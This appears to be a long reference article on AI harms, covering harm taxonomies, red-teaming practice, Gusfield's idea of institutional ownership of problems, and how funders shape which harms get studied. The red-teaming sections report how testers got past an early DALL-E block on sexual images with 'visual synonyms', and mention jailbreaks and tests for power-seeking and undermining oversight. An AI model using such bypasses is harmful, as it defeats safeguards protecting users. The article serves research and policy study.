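# AI Harms Without an Institutional Owner, and Why Lists of Harms Miss Them

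## AI harms and how they are listed and tested for

An AI harm is damage or loss that people, groups, institutions or the environment suffer because someone built or used an artificial intelligence system. A false face match can lead police to detain an innocent person. A hiring program can reject qualified applicants, and the data centres behind chatbots use water and electricity that their neighbours also need. Researchers, companies, legislators and international bodies have sorted such harms into lists, which they use to decide what to study, test for, report and forbid. The lists vary widely in length and authority, and some of the longest are not binding on anyone.

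### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

Writing on AI often confuses four terms that safety engineers distinguish. Harm is the damage itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an advanced AI system is safe enough, gives the engineering definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. An incident is something that happened on a particular date.

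The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, counts only bad effects as risks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts this with ISO 31073, an international standard vocabulary for risk management, which also counts good effects. The ISO vocabulary defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it in terms of people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore follow the ISO vocabulary faithfully and still leave out harm to outsiders, because that harm might never affect the company's own objectives.

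The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition covers four groups of harm: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these harms.

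A finding from OpenAI illustrates these terms. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers working on GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. That tendency is a hazard. Suppose it had reached the public, and a swindler had used a copied voice to talk the user's mother into sending money. The fraud, as a specific event, would be an incident, and the lost savings and distress would be the harm. The risk would be an estimate, made beforehand, of how often copied voices would lead to fraud and how much the victims would lose. If the mother had hung up, Perset and Aranda would classify the near miss as a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would classify it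 as an incident, because their definition includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. From here on, "incident" has that wider sense.

Some harms have no specific date. For example, illustrators' incomes might fall over three years as generated pictures fill the market. The harm would be real to the illustrators, and an economist could estimate the risk, but nobody could name the day it happened. The OECD's wording allows for such a case ("circumstance or series of events"), and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Their table of the dimensions of harm also includes cumulative effects and externalities, the costs that one party's activity imposes on others.

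AI harms are counted more narrowly than they are defined. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and keep between ten and thirty (the OECD gives both figures). The monitor attaches new articles to an event for up to four days. The illustrators would probably appear in it only if a newspaper ran a story about them, and they would then be recorded as an event of that week.

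### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy of AI harms is a list that sorts harms or risks into named categories. Two well-known taxonomies date from just before ChatGPT turned language models, which generate text by predicting words, into a consumer product.

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six areas in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They developed the list through workshops and checked it against the literature. One area, information hazards, covers models that leak private information or correctly infer it, and another covers environmental and socioeconomic harms. In a longer version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) divided the latter area into environmental harm from running the models, worse jobs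 and wider inequality, damage to creative trades, and unequal access to the benefits. They also warned that they had probably missed risks that would become visible only with time.

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and grouped the harms they found into five types. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. One study in their collection measured word error rates in speech recognition of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and others described people changing how they talk so that the system would recognize their speech. Societal harms include damage to shared knowledge, politics, working conditions and the natural world. Shelby and colleagues write that these harms "do not necessarily arise from a single incident".

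Scholars named slow and widely spread harms early and in plain words. Anyone who argues that taxonomies overlook such harms has to explain why these two don't disprove the claim, or specify which taxonomies do overlook them.

Part of the explanation may lie in how people use the lists. Researchers use a taxonomy to decide what to study, and later taxonomies borrow from earlier ones. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large catalogue of AI risks, started from Weidinger's categories. For reporting, shared categories let two countries count the same thing, which is the purpose of the 29 criteria in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. A law needs categories defined precisely enough for a court to apply. Testing needs categories that an evaluator can apply to a model's output, and these can correspond only loosely to actual harm. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark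 from the consortium MLCommons, sorts hazardous content in chatbot replies and states that its list was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a proposal for warning chatbot users about problems as they occur, is an example of a broad list of harms becoming narrower in use. Its categories resemble Weidinger's, but it deliberately leaves out unequal access, lost jobs and environmental harm because these "generally cannot be established from one conversation". Three people applied the list to 100 real conversations and marked 111 problems, only four of which they put under "other". The list therefore covers well what a transcript can show, but this test provides no evidence about the excluded harms, since a lost job would leave no trace in the transcripts for someone to mark as "other".

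### Red-teaming in practice

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its faults. Much of what outsiders know about red-teaming at large AI companies comes from Ahmad and colleagues' description of OpenAI's practice as of November 2024.

The company has testers on its own staff and also recruits academic groups, firms that sell red-teaming as a service, and outside specialists such as scientists, lawyers, doctors and people who know a region's politics. Other organisers invite members of the public to test systems under controlled conditions, as *Reality Check* (2025) describes. The choice of testers affects which harms are found. Testers at outsourcing firms interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) saw their job as simulating attacks to detect technical risks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that most red-teamers employed by companies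 have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

OpenAI's teams first choose which areas to test, and outside experts can then refine or widen the choice. Each area ideally comes with a starting hypothesis that addresses the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour by the model. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were misleading pictures and biased representation. Testers receive instructions that may describe the model, its safeguards, the priority risks and how to write up results. For exploratory work, the instructions are often open-ended.

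Testers usually hand back a set of records. Each record contains either a prompt and the model's output or a whole conversation, along with a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. Company staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. The company uses the useful prompts as starting points for automated tests, which it can easily rerun on later versions of the model.

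Red-teaming findings can change a product before release. When testers of an early DALL-E got round its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", stand-ins for the forbidden content, OpenAI strengthened its defences and then released the system. *Reality Check* describes red-teaming as a way to inform "go/no-go decisions" about deployment, and notes that it needs rules for distinguishing violations from acceptable outputs. But red-teaming does not itself establish how bad a finding must be to stop a launch. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this gap by calling for thresholds set by someone outside the company, along with accountability for the risks that testers discover.

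In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tested how much the instructions affect the results. They took five real instruction sheets, from Anthropic, Meta and others, and had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. An AI attacker followed each version against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model, which shifted them by about 1.31.

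Feffer and colleagues conclude that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". That seems right, though the logic of testing supports it more than the experiment does, since the experiment measured success at finding harms the attacker already knew to look for. The experiment also used software attackers, and a judge model scored each reply separately, so it could not have detected a harm that shows up only across thousands of replies. Instructions also don't fully limit what testers find. OpenAI lists the copied voices among the novel risks that its testers discovered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a more modest claim, that a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low.

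### How a risk assessment differs

Red teams find examples of harmful things a system can do. Assessing the risk requires estimating how often each harm would happen, whom it would affect and how severe it would be, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Safety engineers identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, control and monitor it, set an acceptable level, and document their reasoning. They repeat this process for as long as the system is in use.

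As an illustration, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) rates the hazard of a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. It rates the severity "critical", because discrimination or incitement could injure several people or cause consequential errors for many, and the likelihood "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. A collection of successful attacks could not establish either rating, because attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose their prompts to succeed.

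Khlaaf also objects to borrowing too much from computer security, which gave AI testing much of its vocabulary. Security protects a system from hostile people, while safety protects people from the system, even when it does exactly what its makers intended. A red-teamer who acts as an attacker may never test the ordinary, approved uses in which some harms arise. However, AI red-teaming now covers more than simulated attacks, and OpenAI's campaigns have found uneven performance across groups of users as well as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

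A risk assessment could in principle cover the illustrators' lost income, which no tester can produce in a chat window. But an assessment needs a defined setting, and people use general-purpose models for almost anything. Khlaaf argues that this has made evaluating such models intractable, and proposes that developers first specify the conditions under which a system should operate.

### Models, products, and the date of release

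The trained model is one part of what the public uses. Ahmad and colleagues use the word "system" for the whole, which includes one or more models, data inputs, software, an interface and other components. The same model can be used in a homework helper and a debt collector's phone line, but the harms to look for are different.

Testers may be given a model with no safeguards, a version with some safeguards, a near-final system, or the released product. Testing early versions lets a company learn what the model can do while there is still time to change it, but these versions behave differently from the finished product. The full set of safeguards, including the enforcement of usage rules, can be tested only in the released product, when people are already exposed to it. Companies also keep changing models after launch, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version.

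Monitoring after release is supposed to catch harms that testing misses. It relies on incident reports and, in the case of the OECD's monitor, on news. It can continue for longer than the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, which gave testers between thirty minutes and two weeks. But it depends on public attention, and a harm can continue after news coverage of it fades. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of coverage.

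### Lists that describe and lists that oblige

Weidinger's 21 risks and Shelby's five types describe harms, but a company can agree with both lists and do nothing without breaking any rule. An operational list requires someone to run a test, file a report, pay a fine or hold back a release when a harm on it occurs or looks likely. The policies that OpenAI's staff check red-team findings against are partly operational, as are the published frameworks in which AI companies commit to watching for certain severe dangers.

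The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is a clearer case. It helps determine what certain providers must report to the authorities. In the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which Perset and Aranda reprint, the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD based its own definition partly on the Act's, but its list includes harm to communities, which the Act's does not. Perset and Aranda use that heading for damage to democratic processes in countries that do not treat elections as critical infrastructure. Under the Act, a lawyer might still argue that some of this damage counts as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

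There are decent reasons for an operational list, which obliges people to act, to be the shorter one. People can lose money over it, so they need to know in advance what it covers, and inspectors need to be able to check compliance. The illustrators' falling incomes fit easily under Weidinger's category of damage to creative trades and Shelby's category of societal harms. Under the Act's definition, they count only if somebody can show a breach of protected rights or serious harm to property, and a market that slowly stops paying for drawings may involve neither.

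## What it means for an institution to own a harm

An operational list gives somebody a duty to act. Many people know about the illustrators whose incomes are falling, but nobody has such a duty towards them. The idea of "owning" a problem comes from sociologists, who noticed long before AI that a harm can be well known without being anyone's responsibility.

### Gusfield's account of ownership

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield set out the idea of owning a problem in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of how the United States dealt with drinking and driving. Many things hurt people without becoming public problems, which are matters that people expect officials to act on. Groups compete over which troubles become public problems and how to describe them, and some groups have far more authority than others. A group owns a problem, in Gusfield's sense, when it has the power to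 shape the public definition of it, so that others turn to that group for the facts, the cause and the remedy. Ownership can change hands. Protestant churches largely owned the problem of alcohol in America until Prohibition ended in 1933, then lost it to doctors, researchers and government agencies.

Gusfield also separates causal responsibility, which concerns what brings a problem about, from political responsibility, which concerns who has to do something about it. The two can fall on different parties, as when a health department has to deal with a cholera outbreak it did nothing to cause. *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, a study of American public opinion, makes nearly the same distinction between an issue's origin and its "treatment", and argues that people's opinions on an issue depend mainly on whom they hold responsible for it.

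Some organizations try to avoid political responsibility for a harm, often by offering a different account of its cause. Gusfield calls this disowning. A drinks company can acknowledge that drunk drivers kill people, and even pay for advertisements saying so, while blaming the deaths on a few customers who cannot drink sensibly.

Owning a problem can also be attractive. Gusfield (1989), in *Constructing the Ownership of Social Problems: Fun and Profit in the Welfare State*, describes ownership as the authority to call a condition a problem and to propose what to do about it, which brings a claim on laws, staff and money. The article's examples are the professions that make a living from helping troubled people. If ownership brings these benefits, institutions should be more willing to own harms with identifiable clients than diffuse harms without them, though Gusfield was not writing about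 technology.

### How a definition selects a culprit

A fatal crash on a Saturday night has many causes. The driver had been drinking, the car crumpled badly, the road had no barrier, and the bar had a large car park but no bus stop. Each cause suggests a different owner: the police, car design regulators, highway engineers or town planners.

Gusfield argues that American research and law held the driver responsible for drink-driving crashes. In the summary given by *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (Moore, 2017), they built a "drama of individualism" around the "killer drunk" and located accidents in the motorist's moral failings, "rather than in social institutions or physical environments". Gusfield does not deny that alcohol contributes to crashes, but argues that the facts alone did not settle how to define the problem and that people made a political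 and ethical choice. That choice made arrests and fines the natural remedies, and town planners were not held responsible.

The choice may have been simply practical, because a breath test is cheap and rebuilding a suburb is not. Most of Gusfield's point would still hold, because a cause that is easy to police can draw attention away from causes that are harder to police, whatever share of the deaths each accounts for.

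A consensus about drunk driving formed in the United States in the 1980s. H. L. Ross attributes it to changes in how people thought about accidents and in who owned the problem, rather than to any change in the underlying facts and statistics. The most visible new owner was Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group that a bereaved mother founded in 1980. Although it could not arrest anyone, the group had great power to define the problem.

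### Many hands, responsibility gaps and liability

Three better-known ideas resemble the lack of an owner, and discussions of AI often run them together with it.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thinks people give up too quickly on holding individuals responsible. On the standard view, individuals are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, and several people can meet those conditions at once. An institution can own a harm while the question of blame is still open. Air accident investigators, for example, start work before anyone knows who was at fault. But if a single data centre drains the wells of a district that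 has no water regulator, the cause is known but no institution has to deal with the harm.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap". He argued that the makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame them, and there may be nobody else to blame. The gap depends on the machine doing something its makers could not foresee, so it does not cover a professional who gradually loses a skill by relying on good software that works as everyone expected.

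Legal liability is an obligation to pay or accept punishment once someone has proved a case. It can push companies to take care in advance, but courts do not look for harms or keep count of the ones nobody brings to them. A regulator, by contrast, can own a danger without being liable when someone is harmed.

### A four-part test

Gusfield's kind of ownership is hard to check from outside, since power over a definition leaves few records. The test below is this reference's own working tool, not an established measure. An institution owns a harm to the extent that it has all of the following:

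- **Duty.** A law, a charter or a binding policy obliges it to deal with this harm.
- **Data.** It regularly receives information that would show the harm happening.
- **Budget.** It has money and staff for the purpose.
- **Power to compel.** It can make whoever contributes to the harm change course, even if they would rather not.

By this test, Mothers Against Drunk Driving was a weak owner despite its influence. Ownership is also weaker when the four parts are split among different institutions, because an institution that has the data but lacks the power can only write to the one that has it.

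Three cases show how ownership works. In the first, someone uses a chatbot's advice to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. Police and security services have a duty to prevent such attacks, money to do it, and powers to search, seize and arrest. Their data are less complete because the attacker's conversations are on an AI company's servers. Some AI companies also name such weapons in their frontier safety frameworks, so the harm has both a strong public owner and a private one.

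The second case is a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Here the parts of ownership are split among several institutions. A health ministry may have money for suicide prevention but no chat records. The company has the records but may never learn that its user died. A coroner learns of the death but may have no reason to read the chats. Families have sued chatbot companies, but a court can award damages only after a death, and only if somebody sues.

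In the third case, radiologists read scans with AI assistance for six years and slowly get worse at reading them alone, as some early evidence suggests could happen. A licensing board has a duty to keep incompetent doctors from practicing, but doctors who read well with the software will look competent. If the board never tests them without it, nobody has data on the decline. The hospital gains from faster reading and has no obvious reason to pay for unaided practice that slows it down. The board could perhaps require an unaided test, but it hasn't used that power. Airline pilots, by contrast, have to pass regular checks in simulators.

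| Case | Duty | Data | Budget | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted weapon attack | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Suicide after long chatbot use | Partly | Partly, split between bodies | Partly | Partly, mostly after the event |
| Gradual loss of professional skill | Weak | No | No | Partly, unused |

These scores are judgements, and they would differ between countries and professions. Someone who knows a particular medical board well might change one or two scores in the bottom row, but that would not be nearly enough to make loss of skill score the same as the weapon attack.

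### The objection that someone is always responsible

A sceptic could argue that every harm has an owner. Governments can legislate on nearly anything, and tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them, applies to careless conduct whether or not a statute covers the specific harm. On this view, an "unowned" harm is just one that the usual authorities have not yet addressed.

The objection is partly right. Very few harms lie beyond the reach of every public power, and courts have dealt with injuries that no legislature had listed, so ownership is better treated as a matter of degree. But a legislature's freedom to act does not give it a duty to act, a regular supply of data or a budget. A tort claim requires a claimant with a loss worth suing over, a defendant, and proof that the defendant caused the loss. If the hospital's software fails one night and an out-of-practice radiologist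 misses a tumour, the patient might sue and win. The hospital would then pay for one missed tumour, but the case might not reveal whether the other forty radiologists had lost the same skill.

So it matters whether people disagree about who should act, or whether they agree and nothing obliges that party to do so.

### Whom experts hold responsible

The best evidence on this comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks from the AI risk repository. On most questions they rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per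 risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). Experts combined these into one score from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They also rated each actor's vulnerability from 1 to 5, considering how exposed it is to a risk and how badly it would suffer.

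Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks, and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the same across most of them. Affected people, such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, received 2 to 3 across most risks. Users' ratings were "moderate" at most in the paper's results, but moderate to high for many risks in its discussion section. The order reversed for vulnerability. Users and affected people received medians of 4 to 5 across nearly all risks, while developers typically received 3 to 4, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that supply computing power and data received only 2 for most risks.

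Experts can name a responsible party for nearly every risk on the list, but often nothing forces that party to act. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point by comparing AI with aviation and medicines. As with AI, the public is the most exposed in those industries, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators carry most of the responsibility. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability connect the two groups in aviation and medicines, but Saeri and colleagues write that comparable mechanisms for AI are "nascent or absent".

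The ratings are a weak guide to ownership because each score blends obligation, capability and causal influence. A 5 for developers could mean that they ought to fix the problem, that they could fix it, or that they caused it, so the scores don't preserve Gusfield's distinction between causal and political responsibility. One expert saw this difficulty and rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that calling them responsible for AI risks is like calling judges responsible for crimes. In this expert's view, a regulator's job is to hold the properly responsible actor to account. That fairly describes the power to compel, which a regulator needs in order to own a harm in any meaningful sense.

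Of the panelists who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to the last two groups, which had few members on it. If more of them had taken part, more panelists might have denied that their own institutions were responsible.

For some risks, the actor with the highest rating may also be unable to do much alone. Experts gave five risks a better than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The study's threshold for catastrophe included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues argue that structural problems like the last three belong to competition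 policy, labour protection and governance, because a developer's safety team cannot fix them by changing a model.

### Harms with no column on the severity scale

Overreliance, which covers both emotional dependence on AI and misplaced trust in it, is the study's closest category to both the chatbot suicide and the radiologists. Oddly, it ranked eighth of 24 when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by rated severity.

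This may partly be because everyone could pick overreliance as a top concern, but only experts in the subject rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

The scale makes the second explanation plausible. Its ten columns covered physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy, but not skill, judgement or relationships. An expert worried about radiologists would have had to express that worry as deaths or dollars within five years. One expert did roughly this, noting that a lawyer's reliance on invented citations could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. Another wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which is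 difficult to record in any of the ten columns. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic change.

Harm to AI systems themselves fitted even less well. The 24 risks included the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient, yet no column covered harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to use the human and civil rights column and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which many struggled to do. When asked who was responsible, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They added that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

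### Whom the public holds responsible

Members of the public name much the same parties as the experts. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) asked 960 people in the United States, in an open question, who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Regulators and government appeared in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, end users in 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. People could name more than one party, and 29.5% wanted a joint effort. Few mentioned researchers or auditors. The sample leaned heavily towards people who had used generative AI tools (93%), so the figures are a poor guide to what Americans as a whole think.

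The survey's design also shows how easily a harm can be left out. Li and colleagues built their scenarios from an existing list of the ways generative AI fails, but omitted "resource demands" because this failure tends not to appear in a single user interaction. When asked for their opinion of generative AI's impact, 11.6% of participants still mentioned the environment, and some later called on governments and companies to address the technology's use of water and energy.

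Participants often held users responsible for overreliance. They wanted people to check what a chatbot tells them and to think for themselves, and one wrote that understanding the limitations of generative AI is "really the user's responsibility". Others wanted schools, companies and governments to help users do this. Li and colleagues object to giving people responsibility without power, since users have little clear information about what most models get wrong. The user here resembles Gusfield's motorist. If overreliance is seen as the user's carelessness, the remedy is better habits, and nobody has to ask whether the employer set a pace that left no time for checking.

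## Harm categories set by funders

Foundations and research agencies own very few harms by the four-part test. They have money, but usually no duty to deal with any particular harm and no power to make a company or a hospital change course. They influence which harms get addressed by funding research, because a regulator or a safety team is more likely to act on a harm that somebody has studied.

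### Separate money for safety and for ethics

Research on AI harms has two main traditions. "AI safety" researchers have mostly studied how very capable systems might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. "AI ethics" researchers, including those who work on fairness and accountability, have mostly studied discrimination and other harms from systems already in use. The terms themselves don't require this division. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. They argue that the field departs from this definition, partly by describing its goal as reducing catastrophic risks from future systems.

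The best-known AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It published a first short report on AI risk in 2015. In May 2016 its then leader, Holden Karnofsky, argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject should be a major priority. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years.

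Karnofsky sorted the dangers into misuse, accidents and "other risks". The third group covered changes from widespread use of AI, such as automation that worsens inequality and leaves many people with poorer jobs, so lost work began in the funder's catch-all category. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation was "tentatively less likely" to focus on these risks.

Large grants followed within a year, including about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk by the programme officer in charge, divided the field into strategic risks, about how powerful actors respond to advanced AI, and misalignment risks, about whether AI systems reliably do what people want. Job losses fit neither category well. An older version of the funder's web page reported more than 240 grants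 in this area, and Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* now reports more than 570, without a dollar total.

Other foundations paid for work on ethics. In January 2017, a group that included the Knight Foundation and Omidyar Network announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with MIT and Harvard as its academic homes. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes their aim as reducing developers' influence over the technology. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* has five headings, which are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security, but none for the environment.

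The ten foundations will give much of the $500 million through their own grants, and the pooled fund is smaller. In May 2026 the pooled fund awarded $8 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 and $3 million for a project on giving communities a say in how people use AI. One of the ten went to the AI Now Institute for policy research on labour, climate and government, so environmental harm got some money even though it has no heading of its own.

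Governments have funded both traditions, sometimes alongside private funders associated with the same tradition. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each pledged $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the NSF offered $20 million for research on safe machine learning systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, took a different approach with its grants for "systemic" safety. These were for work on how to protect the systems in which people are using AI, such as health care, energy and finance. The government announced £8.5 million for the grants in May 2024 and opened a first round of £4 million that October, with up to £200,000 for each project. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which is research on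 how to make AI systems act as people intend.

### From a call for proposals to a job title

A grant category starts as only an instruction to applicants. Steps that each look sensible can then turn it into a category of harm that testers and companies use.

Funders begin to set harm categories in the call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work in six areas, including law, company policy and international agreements. It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. The funder said that familiarity with its broad perspective would probably improve applicants' odds, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A lawyer who studies both chatbot fraud and the theft of dangerous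 models would have reason to propose only the work on model theft.

Fellowships then bring in people. Karnofsky's plans in 2016 already included "pipeline building", meaning programmes to increase the number of people who know both the technology and its risks. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the group that grew up around such programmes as an epistemic community, which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career in AI risk, takes a job at an AI company, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evening.

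That account explains how a funder's priorities can outlast a grant, since the student carries them to the next job. It gives less reason to think the priorities are mistaken, because climate scientists and epidemiologists also share values, meetings and career paths. The community is also not closed to economic questions. Coefficient Giving lists research on the economics of AI among the fields where it will fund training and mentorship.

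The effect of a private funder's choice of subject on government testing is easiest to trace in benchmarks. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Two of the resulting benchmarks were LAB-Bench, on biology research tasks, and Cybench, on hacking. Within about a year, the British and American government institutes had used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations.

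The 2023 call was not limited to catastrophes, but its successor, which was open until April 2025 and offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, limited new benchmarks to capabilities that could lead to one. It listed four groups: automating AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight, and cyberattack. Applicants who proposed another capability had to explain specifically how it could lead to catastrophe. The funder also wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days. Even a well-designed test of whether nurses still notice a wrong dose after two years of relying on software would fail nearly every criterion.

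Conferences give researchers a reason to stay with a category, because their careers depend on publishing where colleagues will read their work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three of the conferences specialise in such work, including one on fairness and accountability and one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They used keywords to label 2,874 papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. They then mapped co-authorships and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

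The separation is probably weaker than that figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. The keywords also came from surveys of each field, so two papers on why a model reached its answer could be assigned to different fields if one used the word "transparency" and the other "interpretability". The data also don't cover grants. Philosophers and engineers worried about superintelligence had different training from sociologists worried about policing software, and would probably have gone to different conferences anyway, but separate funding made it easier for them to stay apart.

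Some critics in the ethics tradition argue that concern about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The strongest version of this argument is that safety research has crowded out other research, but the nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers count against it. Ethics research might still have grown faster with the money that went to safety.

Job titles are the hardest step to document. Ahmed and colleagues find members of the safety community throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Once a company employs someone to run cyberattack evaluations, it tests for that harm and reports the results, but no one there has a job description that mentions the illustrators from the earlier example.

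### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at where research effort had gone. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight types. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words that signal high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a proportionate share of the credit.

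The companies published less than half as much as the universities, about 1,527 papers to 3,578 after this adjustment, but other researchers cited the companies' work far more often. Corporate safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Bias was much more prominent in the universities' research. Only 4% of the companies' papers addressed the high-risk areas. Six corporate papers and 16 academic ones dealt with behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery, and Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

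They blame commercial incentives and the influence of ideas about existential risk. A company that studies how its product hurts people may produce evidence for a future lawsuit against it. But the universities, which sell no chatbots, reached only 6%. Access to data explains that better than motive does, because companies hold the records of what users ask and what models reply, while outside researchers mostly have news reports and a few released collections of chats.

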